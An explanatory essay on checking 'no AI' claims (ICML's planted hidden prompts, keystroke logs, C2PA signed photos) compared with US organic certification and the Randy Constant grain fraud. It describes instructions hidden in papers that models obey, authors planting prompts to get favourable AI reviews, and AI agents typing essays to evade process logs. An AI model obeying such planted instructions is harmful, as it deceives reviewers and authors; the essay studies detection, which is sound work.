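The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 1 in 10,000. This is a family-wise error rate, meaning that it covers the whole batch of roughly 53,000 reviews. Pangram's published rate is also about 1 in 10,000, but it applies to each text separately, so Pangram would wrongly flag about five of 53,000 human-written reviews.

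The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* by Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025). One of them, the computer scientist Nihar Shah, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair. They wanted an error rate that did not depend on how people write. A detector that relies on style may be right on average and still repeatedly accuse someone whose own writing resembles AI text. Writing habits also change as people read more AI text, so old reviews are a poor guide to new ones.

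Random phrases avoid both problems. Suppose a person writes a review unaided, and it happens to contain k of the N phrases on the organisers' list. The organisers drew the paper's phrase at random, and the reviewer did not know which one they drew. The chance that it is one of the k in her review is therefore k/N. Her style affects the result only through k, which the organisers can count. For a batch of reviews, they add up the counts:

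**chance of at least one wrongful flag ≤ (k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + …) / N**

Rao and colleagues tested this on 10,022 reviews from the 2021 ICLR conference, written before ChatGPT existed. Their list contained 109,989 invented citations, each made of a common surname and a year. Reviewers' real citations matched the list about 320 times in total, so the chance of a wrongful flag anywhere in the batch was at most 320/109,989, or about 0.3%.

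A standard correction for multiple tests would have failed here because it divides the tolerated error equally among the reviews. A 1% limit for the batch allows each review an error rate of about one in a million, but the smallest possible chance of a wrongful match is 1 in 109,989, so the test could never flag anyone. Rao and colleagues' sum works because most human reviews contain none of the listed phrases and add nothing to the total. If the total is still too high, the organisers can set aside the reviews or phrases that add most to it, provided they do so before looking up which phrase belongs to which paper.

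The list has to be long and its phrases rare. When Rao and colleagues used 1,000 uncommon technical terms instead, almost every human review contained at least one. They also added 100 AI-written reviews with planted markers to the human ones, and limited the chance of any wrongful flag to 1%. The test caught all 100 AI-written reviews when the markers were invented citations, but none when they were technical terms. It flagged no human reviews in either case.

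ICML made coincidences rarer still by requiring two phrases. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases gives about 14.5 billion possible pairs. If each of the 53,000 reviews happened to contain eight dictionary phrases, there would be 28 pairs per review and about 1.5 million in all. Dividing 1.5 million by 14.5 billion gives roughly 0.0001, so the organisers' figure is plausible even if ordinary reviews contain several of the phrases.

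The figure accounts only for coincidence. The manual check mattered because the software could also make a mistake, or a reviewer could quote the hidden instruction.

### How much the check missed

The 795 flagged reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, including those by people who had not promised to avoid AI. The more useful figure is the 1.5% flagged among the 53,000 reviews under Policy A. The check caught about 4.5% of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under that policy.

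Both percentages are lower bounds on the share who broke the rule. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, so some pasted reviews would have gone undetected. The 80% figure applies only when a reviewer gives the file to a model and uses its answer, so it is not the detection rate for all violations. Agarwal and colleagues say the check may catch only some of "the most egregious and careless uses" and is not hard to evade.

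Kim and colleagues compared the marker with two other measures: an anonymous survey of reviewers in July and a Pangram check on a sample of reviews. The Pangram figures below come from reviewers who would accept either policy and whom the organisers assigned to one at random.

| Measure | Policy A (no models) | Policy B (limited use) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews flagged by the planted marker | 1.5% | 2.9% |
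| Reviewers who said they had used a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews Pangram classed as AI-generated or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The survey excluded reviewers the conference had caught, so 22.5%, taken at face value, is the chance that a Policy A reviewer who passed the check had still used a model. Including the 506 caught reviewers raises the share to about 26%. On these numbers, the check caught roughly one violator in six, and a pass lowered the chance that a reviewer had used AI only from 26% to 22.5%. An author who received a review without the two phrases learned almost nothing about whether the reviewer had used AI.

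These are rough estimates. Only 1,486 people completed the survey, and reviewers who had won awards for their reviews were overrepresented, although correcting for this barely changed the result. Pangram's much higher figure may partly reflect the use of grammar checkers that run on language models, which Policy A excused. Some respondents may also have forgotten that they used AI or preferred not to admit it. Either way, far more people broke the promise than the marker detected.

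Across both policies, reviewers most often reported using AI to polish their own text and to understand the paper. Neither use necessarily leaves the planted phrases in a review. Policy A prohibited both, but they are much more limited than having a model write the whole review.

The reviewers in the table's last row were randomly assigned a policy, so the gap of about 13 percentage points is good evidence that Policy A still reduced AI use. The penalty may also deter violations in future years, since a reviewer who uses AI to save an evening's work now risks losing a paper that took months.

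### The dispute over hidden prompts

The NeurIPS conference put hidden prompts in its papers later in 2026, and several reviewers objected publicly. NeurIPS bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, because the papers are confidential, but allows chatbots for background research. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who wrote that a trap presuming bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on".

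The charge of deception seems weaker against ICML. Its reviewers had accepted the rule and affirmed that they had followed it, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues argue that acting against broken promises protects trust among researchers. Authors who had asked for a review without AI were relying on the reviewers' word. Shah told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews, but he helped invent the method and is not a neutral judge of its popularity. Several people in Kim and colleagues' survey praised the check but thought it was "already obsolete".

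Hidden prompts can also harm innocent authors. Auer initially rejected the first NeurIPS paper he reviewed because he thought its authors had planted the prompt, and he withdrew the flag only after finding prompts in a second paper. His suspicion was reasonable, since some authors have inserted hidden instructions telling models to write favourable reviews. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) distinguishes such instructions from a trap, which exposes AI use without benefiting the author. A reviewer who finds a hidden prompt may not know which kind it is or who put it there.

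The NeurIPS committee says that when reviewers notice the prompts and ask about them, it tells them not to penalise the paper. Reviewers who notice a prompt but don't ask may still penalise the paper. ICML had forbidden authors to plant prompts, and Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that offenders might have all their papers rejected. Two days after reviewing began, ICML added that it would not penalise prompts meant only to detect AI use.

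Markers can also interfere with permitted AI use. Policy B allowed reviewers to give papers to a model, and those papers contained the hidden instruction too. A reviewer who asked a model for help with her wording might have ended up with two irrelevant phrases in her review. The organisers took no action over the 2.9% of Policy B reviews that the check flagged. This was the right decision, because nobody could tell from the phrases whether a model had polished the review or written it.

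Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and doesn't address the larger problems of peer review. Her view has some support in the survey, where people who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload or said the rules were unclear. This is a good argument for giving reviewers fewer papers, but a weaker one against checking a promise that authors relied on.

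### When a planted marker can be used

ICML's guarantee against wrongful flags depends on drawing phrases at random separately for each paper. Atito found the same prompt in all four of the NeurIPS papers she reviewed. If the phrases were also the same, the calculation behind ICML's figure would not apply. The examples The Transmitter published were also ordinary enough for a person to have written them. The NeurIPS committee would not discuss the details because it said doing so would make the prompts less effective.

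This method also depends on a strict rule. Policy A prohibited using a model's answer to the paper, whatever the reviewer had asked for, so the two phrases were enough to prove a breach. If a rule allows some uses, a checker needs further evidence of what the model did.

The detection rate may fall over time. Rao and colleagues point out that the method relies on models obeying instructions hidden in documents, which security researchers usually regard as a weakness. If AI companies fix this, the check will catch fewer people, although a flag will remain just as reliable.

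Above all, the checker must control the material the person works from. Conferences and funding agencies do, because they send reviewers the papers or proposals to review. Rao and colleagues tried the method on 52 grant proposals, and the model they tested included the invented citation in 89% of its reviews. A teacher who hands out a text for students to analyse could also plant a marker in it. A publisher usually can't do this with a novelist, because it doesn't supply a text for the novelist to work from.

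## Recording the work as it is made

A publisher can ask a novelist to write in software that records her work. The record can show which sentence she wrote first and how often she changed it. Photographers can use a camera that signs each picture as it is taken. Both methods are limited because they record only what happens on the device.

### What a record of writing contains

The simplest record is a version history. Google Docs saves dated versions of a document, and several products replay them so that a teacher can see how an essay was written. A page that appeared all at once stands out, although the writer may have pasted it from her own notes.

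A keystroke log is much more detailed. Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, built one into a web page. It recorded when a writer pressed and released each key, where the cursor was and how the text changed. Software can use these records to measure how long she paused and identify what she deleted, inserted or pasted. If she types "The minister lied", waits eight seconds and replaces "lied" with "was mistaken", the log preserves the original wording and the pause, which are missing from the finished text.

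Anyone can edit an ordinary log, so a checker needs a way to detect tampering. The usual method starts with a hash, a short code that software computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash. The record-keeper signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record has not changed since. A timestamp from an independent service adds evidence that the record existed by a certain date, which makes it harder to backdate fabricated drafts.

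A signature protects a record but doesn't guarantee that the record was complete or accurate to begin with. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that checking a signed image cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. An author who ran the recording software and held its secret key could also sign a log she had made up.

### From an instructor's rules to a public certificate

*Humanly* describes a writing tool that covers every step from setting rules to publishing a certificate. An instructor or editor first chooses whether to turn AI help off, allow only polishing, allow only chat, or allow both. She can also block pasting, set a time limit and supply reading material. The writer sees the rules before starting, and the software stores them with the document so that later readers know which rules applied.

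As the writer works, Humanly logs typing, deletions, pasting, requests to its built-in AI assistant, and each time she leaves or returns to the page. It also flags five suspicious patterns, including text that accumulates unusually fast and text with no recorded source. When she finishes, Humanly freezes the log and issues a certificate containing the rules, the log, a replay, and figures for how much text she typed, pasted or took from the assistant. Anyone with the link can inspect the certificate and use Humanly's public key to check that nobody has changed the signed fields. Anyone can also install Humanly on their own server, so a careful reader should check whose server issued the certificate.

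The developers asked three groups of 30 paid participants to set rules, write under them, or read certificates, and then to rate the experience out of 5. The readers gave the highest scores, 4.34 for ease of use and 4.36 for fairness and trust. Writers gave 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety, and some were uneasy about such detailed recording. The study measured opinions and did not test whether readers could tell an honest session from a dishonest one.

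The developers also tested whether Humanly could catch AI agents. An agent that controls a browser can type an essay key by key, so the log shows typing and no pasting. Humanly's detector tries to identify such agents from their typing rhythm and editing patterns. On a 20-minute essay task, it flagged none of 17 people and caught 17 of 20 sessions run by an agent using GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same logs, caught 18 of the agent sessions but wrongly flagged one person. The sample of people was small, and a detector with a 16% false positive rate would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 17.

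### Copying from another screen

Reading AI text from a phone and typing it by hand is an easier way to cheat than using an agent. Humanly's detector looks for automated typing, so hand-copying should not trigger it. *Humanly* acknowledges that a writer can copy out AI text, dictate it or pass it through another device. The log may show that a writer left the page, but not where she went, and she doesn't need to leave the page to copy from a phone.

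Suppose 10% of writers cheat, half of them with agents and half by copying from a phone. At the rates from Humanly's test, a pass from the typing detector would lower the chance that a writer had cheated from 10% to about 6%. If all the cheaters copied from a phone, the chance would stay at 10%.

Researchers have tried to detect hand copying from typing patterns. Crossley and colleagues collected essays that people had composed before ChatGPT's release, then paid other people to retype 500 of the better ones. On average, the copyists paused for 0.75 seconds and deleted 17 words, compared with 1.65 seconds and 115 words for the original writers. A program using 65 such measures classified 297 of 300 test essays correctly. However, the copyists had no reason to disguise their copying. Crossley and colleagues also discuss two supposedly original essays that the program classed as copied, although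 their results table lists only one. Both writers had revised almost nothing, and the researchers could not tell whether the two had planned their sentences carefully or had used an early AI model.

Copying is harder to detect when the writer rewords the text as she types. Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, asked students to paraphrase a chatbot's answers. Two detection programs had F1 scores of 97–99% in simpler tests, in which people either typed freely or retyped a set text, but only about 76% on the paraphrased answers. A third program scored 87% on those answers. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cheats caught. Forged keystroke timings based on a student's earlier typing also made the detectors substantially less accurate, though training them on such forgeries helped.

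In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) proposes a measure that should be harder to forge. People composing a text tend to pause longer before difficult words, while copyists type at a steadier pace. The correlation between difficulty and pause length is typically 0.35–0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, argues that a forger would have to fit every pause to the text. But a simple language model can supply the difficulty scores, so a forger's software could presumably use one to time its pauses. In tests that included several kinds of forgery, Condrey's classifier had an AUROC of 0.83. Given one genuine session and one fake, it would mistake the fake for the genuine one about one time in six.

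None of these methods would catch a writer who took her plot from a chatbot and then wrote every sentence herself. Her log would contain the pauses and revisions of original writing because she was composing the sentences.

### What a signed photograph establishes

The best-known standard for signed images comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which grew out of projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera to support the standard, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

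Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a camera manual page, explains that the photographer first loads a digital certificate so that checking software can recognise the camera's signature. For each picture, the camera records details such as the camera used, the date and time, and the photographer. It combines these with a hash of the image and signs the result, which C2PA calls a manifest or Content Credential.

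If she edits the picture in compatible software, the program adds a new signed manifest that can list each edit and identify any made by AI. If she crops it in a program that doesn't support the standard, the crop may go unrecorded. The next compatible program then signs the cropped file, and its signature implicitly certifies the crop.

A viewer can check whether the protected parts of the file have changed since the last signature, and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. She usually can't recheck the original photograph because the edited file doesn't contain it, so she relies on the editing program's record that it checked the original.

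These checks concern a file's source and integrity and don't establish that no AI was involved. A signed photograph of a computer screen has a valid signature even if the screen shows an AI-generated picture. Signing software separate from the camera's hardware provides even less assurance because, as *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out, it cannot verify whether the pixels came from the sensor. A missing credential isn't a sign of AI either, since screenshots and most uploads remove it.

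The signing itself can also fail. In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several frames into one picture. He converted an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's file format and used this mode to make the camera sign it. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes Nikon's email to customers, which warned that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

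Revoking a certificate works only if the checking software looks for revocations, and the C2PA standard makes this optional. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues ran an AI image signed by Horshack's camera through two checkers that conform to the standard. More than six months after the revocation, Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid. The other reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The researchers also replaced a picture's timestamp without detection, which matters to anyone trying to prove that a work existed before an AI model did. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet. Many of the flaws look fixable, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro and the January 2026 version of the standard include some of the changes they suggested.

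### Supervising the maker

To rule out a second device, somebody has to watch or question the person making the work. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Remedy | What it makes harder | What it leaves open | Cost in privacy and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised room | Copying from a phone or another screen | Text or ideas memorised beforehand | Searches, constant observation, a fixed time and place |
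| Oral examination | Submitting work one doesn't understand | AI text that the author has studied | Little intrusion, but many hours for examiners |
| Live performance | Passing off synthetic singing or playing as one's own | Songs that AI wrote | Little intrusion, but rehearsal and travel |
| Studio witness | Adding AI-generated tracks during a session | Lyrics or tunes prepared at home, or a dishonest witness | Another person present throughout |

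Supervising writers in a room is practical for a three-hour essay but not for a novel. Video supervision avoids the need for a room, but it puts a camera in the writer's home and can miss a phone outside the frame. Fifteen-minute oral examinations for 200 students take 50 hours of examiners' time, so a university might reserve them for doubtful cases.

For long works, interviewing the writer about the drafts seems to be the check most worth the effort. An editor who has read the version history can ask why a character disappeared in the third draft or why two chapters changed places. A writer who made those decisions can usually discuss them, whereas someone who copied out a finished text would have few real changes to explain. Honest writers also forget things, so after a poor answer the editor should ask more questions before making an accusation.

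Performers need a different test for each claim. A live show supports a singer's claim about her voice, but a no-AI label that covers songwriting would need evidence recorded while she was writing the song.

### Who bears the burden

There is little direct evidence about which writers keystroke checks misjudge. Condrey lists groups whose typing may mislead the method, including second-language writers, people with motor impairments, blind writers and elderly people, but gives no error rates. The checks may wrongly clear some dishonest writers as well as wrongly accuse honest ones. For example, second-language writers often pause to find a word, which could make their copying look like composition.

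The method barely works for some disabled writers. When someone types by moving her eyes, the timing reflects the device more than her thinking. Someone who dictates produces no keystrokes while composing, and in a system like Humanly her sentences might look like text from an unrecorded source. An able-bodied novelist who drafts in longhand has a similar problem, because her log will look like copying when she types up her notebooks.

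Condrey cites one encouraging study of large-scale writing tests, in which keystroke detectors made similar errors across demographic groups, apart from a small difference by gender. This is weak reassurance for the few people who write with a switch or a screen reader. Condrey also suggests comparing each writer's typing with a sample of their own. But *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features in Longitudinal Student Writing* found that typing measures varied systematically with the teaching context, so a sample from one kind of task may be a poor guide to how someone types in another.

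Recording also reduces everyone's privacy, because typing rhythm can identify a person. *Benchmark Keystroke Biometrics Accuracy From High-Stakes Writing Tasks* describes software that judged whether the same person had typed two essays, with an error rate of 4.7%. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which 100 keystrokes were enough to pick one person out of 1,000. A conference that logged its reviewers' typing to check for AI would therefore hold data that could identify anonymous reviewers.

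Condrey proposes rounding the timings to 5 milliseconds, which hardly affects a two-second pause but blurs the fine rhythm that identifies a typist. This may not be enough, because in earlier research that Condrey cites, rounding to 15 milliseconds raised the error rate of identification by only 4.2%. Rounding also doesn't stop the replay from showing a reader every sentence the writer deleted.

Hiding sensitive details can weaken a photographer's record. Someone who films police violence may need to remove her name and location before publishing. Google's Pixel 10 Pro allows for this by leaving the location outside the signed part of the file, which let Golaszewski and colleagues insert a false location without invalidating the signature. They suggest handling such removals with additional signatures.

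### Records as protection for honest makers

The best argument for process records is that they help innocent people. Jamir Nazir, the Commonwealth prizewinner, faced a public accusation based on a detector's score. A writer in that position could answer with a signed log made before the accusation, which would be much better evidence than drafts assembled afterwards.

Such a log helps even though a cheat could fake one, because faking a long one takes work. At 52 words a minute, the average typing speed that Condrey cites, retyping an 80,000-word novel takes about 26 hours, while retyping a 500-word peer review takes about ten minutes. For the novel, the cheat would also have to invent months of plausible revisions, or have software do it. A log is therefore much stronger evidence for a novel written over many sessions than for a review written in one evening, although the novelist also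 gives up far more privacy to produce it.

This protection could become a burden if everyone comes to expect a record. C2PA's guide says "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, though the coalition says it doesn't want to create a two-tier system. If most publishers began asking for logs, people who dictate, draft on paper or dislike being watched would look suspicious.

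*Humanly* recommends using certificates to assist a human reviewer and warns against treating them as automatic verdicts of misconduct. It also calls for clear rules on who can see a recording, how long the operator keeps it, and whether the public gets a summary or the full replay. For most authors, it would be sensible to keep the full record private and show it to one agreed examiner if somebody challenges the work.

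## Organic certification: inspecting how food was produced

Organic farmers in the United States have worked under national rules since October 2002, and those rules require them to keep records for inspectors. The records describe fields, grain stores and deliveries that an inspector can go and look at, whereas a novelist's typing log covers only what happened on one device. A claim that something was not used should therefore be easier to check for organic food than for writing, but some organic frauds have still gone on for years.

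### A claim about what the farmer did not do

The word "organic" on a bag of flour describes how a farmer grew the wheat. The rules require some practices, such as looking after the soil, but much of what the buyer pays extra for is what the farmer did not do. She avoided most synthetic pesticides and fertilisers and did not plant genetically modified seed. The US Department of Agriculture's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023), a major enforcement rule, treats organic products as credence goods for both shoppers and companies that buy ingredients.

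The organic claim is at least much more precise than "no AI". USDA keeps a National List of exceptions to the general rules, and a 15-seat citizen panel, the National Organic Standards Board, reviews it substance by substance. The Organic Trade Association's *Spring 2026 National Organic Standards Board Meeting Report* (2026) describes some typical decisions. The board voted to allow pear ester, which helps control a moth in orchards, but restricted versions that spread it in tiny plastic capsules. It refused to add chitosan, which winemakers use to clarify wine, partly because its manufacturing process makes it synthetic. These votes are only recommendations until USDA turns them into rules. The reviews are tedious, but a farmer can look up a substance before she uses it, and her inspector can consult the same list.

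### From the farmer's plan to the penalty

A farm that wants certification first writes an organic system plan, which sets out what it will grow, which substances it will use, how it will keep organic crops apart from others and what records it will keep. The farm sends the plan to a certifier, a private organisation or state agency that USDA has accredited. The certifier reviews the plan, sends an inspector and decides whether to issue a certificate.

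After that, an inspector must visit at least once a calendar year. She compares the plan with what she sees on the farm and with paperwork such as seed receipts, spraying records and invoices. She can also take samples of soil, water, seeds, plants or finished products for laboratory testing. USDA audits the certifiers.

USDA says it resolves most investigations once the farm or business complies, which can mean fixing the violation, getting certified or leaving the organic market. In more serious cases, it can publish a fraudulent certificate on its website or take the business before an administrative law judge, and a farm can lose its certification. According to the Organic Trade Association's *Rescheduled Virtual Fall 2025 National Organic Standards Board Meeting Report* (2026), USDA received 755 complaints in 2025, resolved 700 of them and imposed more than $845,000 in civil penalties.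 Prison sentences require criminal prosecution, for example for wire fraud.

### A tolerance for contamination

An organic farmer who follows every rule may still harvest food with pesticide on it, because wind can carry a neighbour's spray and some chemicals stay in the soil for decades. If organic food had to be free of pesticides, many such farmers would fail.

The US rules deal with this by setting a limit. A farmer can't sell a crop as organic if it contains a prohibited pesticide at more than 5% of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tolerance, which is the most of that pesticide that the ordinary crop may legally contain. If the EPA allows 10 parts per million of a pesticide on apples, for example, the organic limit is 0.5 parts per million. Where the EPA has set no tolerance for a pesticide on a given crop, certifiers' instructions have used a default of 0.01 parts per million,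 according to an earlier recommendation in the National Organic Standards Board's *Residue Testing for a Global Supply Chain*.

This kind of limit becomes more useful as laboratories improve. The Heartland Health Research Alliance (2025), which is developing a database of residue results, attributes part of the recent rise in positive samples to better laboratory technology. Under a zero-residue rule, a farm that had changed nothing could lose its organic sales because its certifier switched to a more sensitive laboratory.

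The limit is a weak test because it measures residue, while the organic claim is about how the farmer grew the crop. A farmer who deliberately sprays a crop, then waits for most of the chemical to break down, may end up with residue under 5%. She has broken the rules, but the provision that bars a crop from organic sale mentions only the residue. In January 2026 the National Organic Standards Board voted 12–0 to recommend that intentional use should also bar the sale, whatever the laboratory finds. The board's *Residue Testing for a Global Supply Chain* (2025) quotes commenters who had complained that the unclear wording led to inconsistent enforcement and delays in removing fraudulent products. The change seems logical to me, because the tolerance exists to excuse accidents and shouldn't protect someone who sprayed on purpose.

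### How often certifiers test

The law that created the organic programme in 1990 required periodic residue testing. Twenty years later, USDA's inspector general visited four certifiers and found that none of them did any. USDA's *National Organic Program; Periodic Residue Testing* (2012) recounts that the certifiers had thought the regulations required tests only in certain circumstances. If these four certifiers tested products at all, they did so only when they had a particular reason.

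In response, USDA has required each certifier since January 2013 to test samples every year from at least 5% of the operations it certifies. A certifier with fewer than 30 operations must test at least one.

If certifiers chose operations at random, a farm would have a 95% chance of escaping a test in any one year. Its chance of escaping for ten years in a row would be 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%, so it would have about a 40% chance of at least one test:

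**chance of a test within ten years = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%**

Tests can also miss violations. If a test detects half of them, a farmer who cheats every year has a 2.5% chance of being caught each year and about a 22% chance over ten years. That is a fairly weak deterrent by itself, given the money at stake. The price premium for organic food can be as little as 5% for vegetables but well over 100% for beef.

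The 5% minimum also counts a small vegetable farm and a huge grain operation equally. A commenter on the 2012 rule objected to this, and others called the figure arbitrary. USDA replied that a percentage of operations was simple to follow and that certifiers could consider size and risk when choosing whom to test. But certifiers pay for the tests themselves, and the National Organic Standards Board's *Residue Testing for a Global Supply Chain* (2026) says they sometimes choose the cheapest testing plan instead of testing the riskiest operations.

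This 2026 proposal would require every certifier to combine random selection with selection by risk. Both would be useful to a hypothetical certifier that has 1,000 farms, considers 100 of them risky, and can afford 50 tests.

| How the certifier spends 50 tests | Yearly chance of a test for a risky farm | For any other farm |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 5% | 5% |
| All on risky farms | 50% | 0% |
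| 30 on risky farms, 20 at random among the rest | 30% | 2.2% |

Testing only the risky farms catches the most cheats if the certifier is right about which farms are risky, but a farmer who manages to look safe then knows nobody will test her. The board's subcommittee originally leaned towards selecting purely by risk, but changed its mind after commenters pointed out that random tests are a good deterrent.

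The full board voted 10 to 0 in May 2026 to send the proposal back to the subcommittee. The objections were to other parts, mainly a plan to notify buyers who had already received a contaminated product, so mixing the two kinds of selection still seems to have wide support.

### Randy Constant's grain

Randy Constant, a farmer from Chillicothe, Missouri, ran the largest known organic fraud in the United States. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, in *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019), he admitted to a scheme that involved at least $142 million in grain sales between 2010 and 2017. He sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain and falsely marketed over 90% of it as organic. His 2016 sales equaled about 7% of the comparable organic corn grown in the country and 8% of the organic soybeans. Most of the grain was fed to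 chickens and cattle, whose meat and other products were also sold as organic.

Constant had certified organic fields in Nebraska and Missouri, and he told customers that his grain came from them. Some of it came from non-organic growers, some came from his certified fields after they had been sprayed with forbidden chemicals, and some was a mixture of organic and conventional grain. Modern Farmer's *The Inside Story of One of the Biggest Organic Farm Scams* (2020) describes how an inspector could visit a small working organic farm and find nothing wrong, while Constant mixed its crop into a far larger amount of conventional grain at the point of sale. The certificate was genuine, but it showed only that he had organic fields, not that the grain in a particular truck had grown there.

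A laboratory had found a problem years earlier. Roseboro (2020), in *Major newspaper cites Organic & Non-GMO Report as first media outlet*, recalls a railcar of supposedly organic soybeans that reached a processor in 2007, with Constant's signature on the shipping document. One sample was 20% genetically modified. The laboratory's owner said that somebody had either mixed the beans by accident or was trying to make quick money. Constant denied wrongdoing, the processor lost $100,000, and an investigation by Nevada's state certifier led nowhere. The test detected the modified beans but couldn't show whether fraud was involved, and nobody followed it up well enough to find out.

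According to The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* (2019), other feed producers eventually told federal investigators that Constant's prices were too low for grain that was really organic. Mark Kastel, founder of an organic watchdog that assisted the investigation, said it would never have happened without those reports. The rival producers had an advantage over an inspector because they knew what organic grain cost to grow and were losing sales.

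In August 2019 a judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison. Three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him received between 3 and 24 months, and a fifth man later received nearly two years. Constant died a few days after his sentencing, apparently by suicide.

### Comparing the harvest with the sales

A mass balance is an audit that checks whether a farm could have produced what it sold. The inspector adds up all the organic grain the farm could have had and subtracts what it kept or used:

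**most it could have sold = opening stock + harvest + certified purchases − own use − closing stock**

A hypothetical farm has 400 certified acres of corn that yield 120 bushels an acre, so it harvests 48,000 bushels. It started the year with 5,000 bushels in store, bought 3,000 from a certified neighbour, fed 4,000 to its own cattle and had 2,000 left at the end. It could have sold at most 50,000 bushels of organic corn. If its sales invoices add up to 80,000, the other 30,000 bushels, which would have taken another 250 acres to grow, came from somewhere else.

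The inspector never knows a farm's yield exactly, so a careful cheat can sell some ordinary corn as organic without being caught. If a 400-acre farm grows 120 bushels an acre and she accepts anything up to 140 as plausible, the farm can add 20 bushels of ordinary corn per acre. That comes to 8,000 bushels, about a sixth of its honest sales. She can narrow the gap by checking weighing records from the harvest and what neighbouring farms produced that year.

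Constant's fraud was probably far larger than such a gap. His sales averaged roughly 1.6 million bushels a year. Even if he had sold only corn, at a generous yield of 150 bushels an acre, he would have needed about 11,000 acres, and soybeans yield much less. But a mass balance works only if the auditor sees all the sales. Constant sold much of his grain through a brokerage he owned, so an auditor who checked only the farm's books could have missed the fraud.

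His three methods also leave different kinds of evidence:

| What Constant sold as organic | Mass balance | Residue or genetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Grain from growers who weren't organic | Reveals it if total sales exceed what the certified fields could yield | Reveals it only if the grain still carries traces |
| Grain from certified fields after spraying | Misses it, because the acreage and harvest match | Reveals it if enough of the chemical remains |
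| Organic grain mixed with ordinary grain | Reveals it if the added amount is large | Can reveal modified soybeans, as in 2007, but mixing dilutes residues |

The two checks are worth combining because they fail for different reasons, but some violations could still get past both. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Iowa prosecuted Mark Haines, a farmer who planted treated seed, which organic rules forbid, hid this from his certifier, and sold over $6.5 million of grain as organic. The harvest from treated seed could match the acreage, and because seed treatments are small amounts of chemical applied before planting, the grain might carry little or no detectable residue months later. Evidence of that violation is more likely to be in a seed shed or a supplier's invoices.

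### What the 2023 rule added

Food often changes hands many times between the farm and the shop. USDA's 2023 rule gives the example of organic eggs. A certified farm grows corn for the hens' feed, but an uncertified trader buys it and puts it in uncertified storage. An uncertified broker arranges a sale to a certified grain supplier, and the buyer and seller never learn each other's names. The supplier mixes the corn with imported corn and sells it to a feed mill, which sells feed to the egg farm. Before the rule, inspectors visited the certified businesses but had no authority over the uncertified ones.

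In a South Dakota case involving $71 million of falsely labelled grain and oilseeds, USDA revoked the business's organic certifications, but the people responsible for the fraud set up new brokerages, which didn't need certification at the time.

The new rule, which businesses had to follow from March 2024, extended certification to importers and many brokers and traders. Every annual inspection must now include a mass balance, and inspectors must trace products back to the previous certified business in the supply chain. Certifiers must inspect at least 5% of the operations they certify without warning each year. The Counter reported in 2019 that farms usually had days or weeks of notice. Every organic shipment into the country now needs an electronic import certificate.

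USDA says these changes would have helped stop Constant earlier. That is plausible for the grain he bought from others, since he would have had trouble passing either a mass-balance check or a trace back to the field. It is less clear for the fields he had sprayed.

It is hard to say whether the rule has reduced fraud overall. In 2024 a USDA official said that up to 95% of import certificates were valid, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* (2025). This is good evidence that importers are doing the paperwork, but not that fraud has fallen, because Constant also had valid paperwork.

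The figures for shipments stopped at the border are also hard to interpret. In 2025, according to USDA (2026), officials seized or refused about 20 metric tons of goods and diverted another 12,000 tons to the conventional market. The Gilmer Mirror's *Organic Insider* (2026), a reprint of a USDA bulletin, gives 417 tons blocked and 62 tons diverted for the first half of 2026. The drop in the total could mean that fewer people are trying to cheat, that officials are catching fewer of them, or that 2025 included a couple of big shipments. A 2017 investigation found three fraudulent shipments of corn and soybeans that each weighed between 16,000 and 21,000 tons, more than everything officials stopped in 2025.

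A more convincing use of the new approach is a mass balance for a whole country. The United States imported $552 million of organic beef from Uruguay in 2025, which is a lot for a small country. USDA staff visited farms and slaughterhouses there and reviewed the national system that tracks each animal from birth. They concluded that Uruguay had enough organic livestock to account for the exports. They found some weaknesses in certifiers' checks but no major violations.

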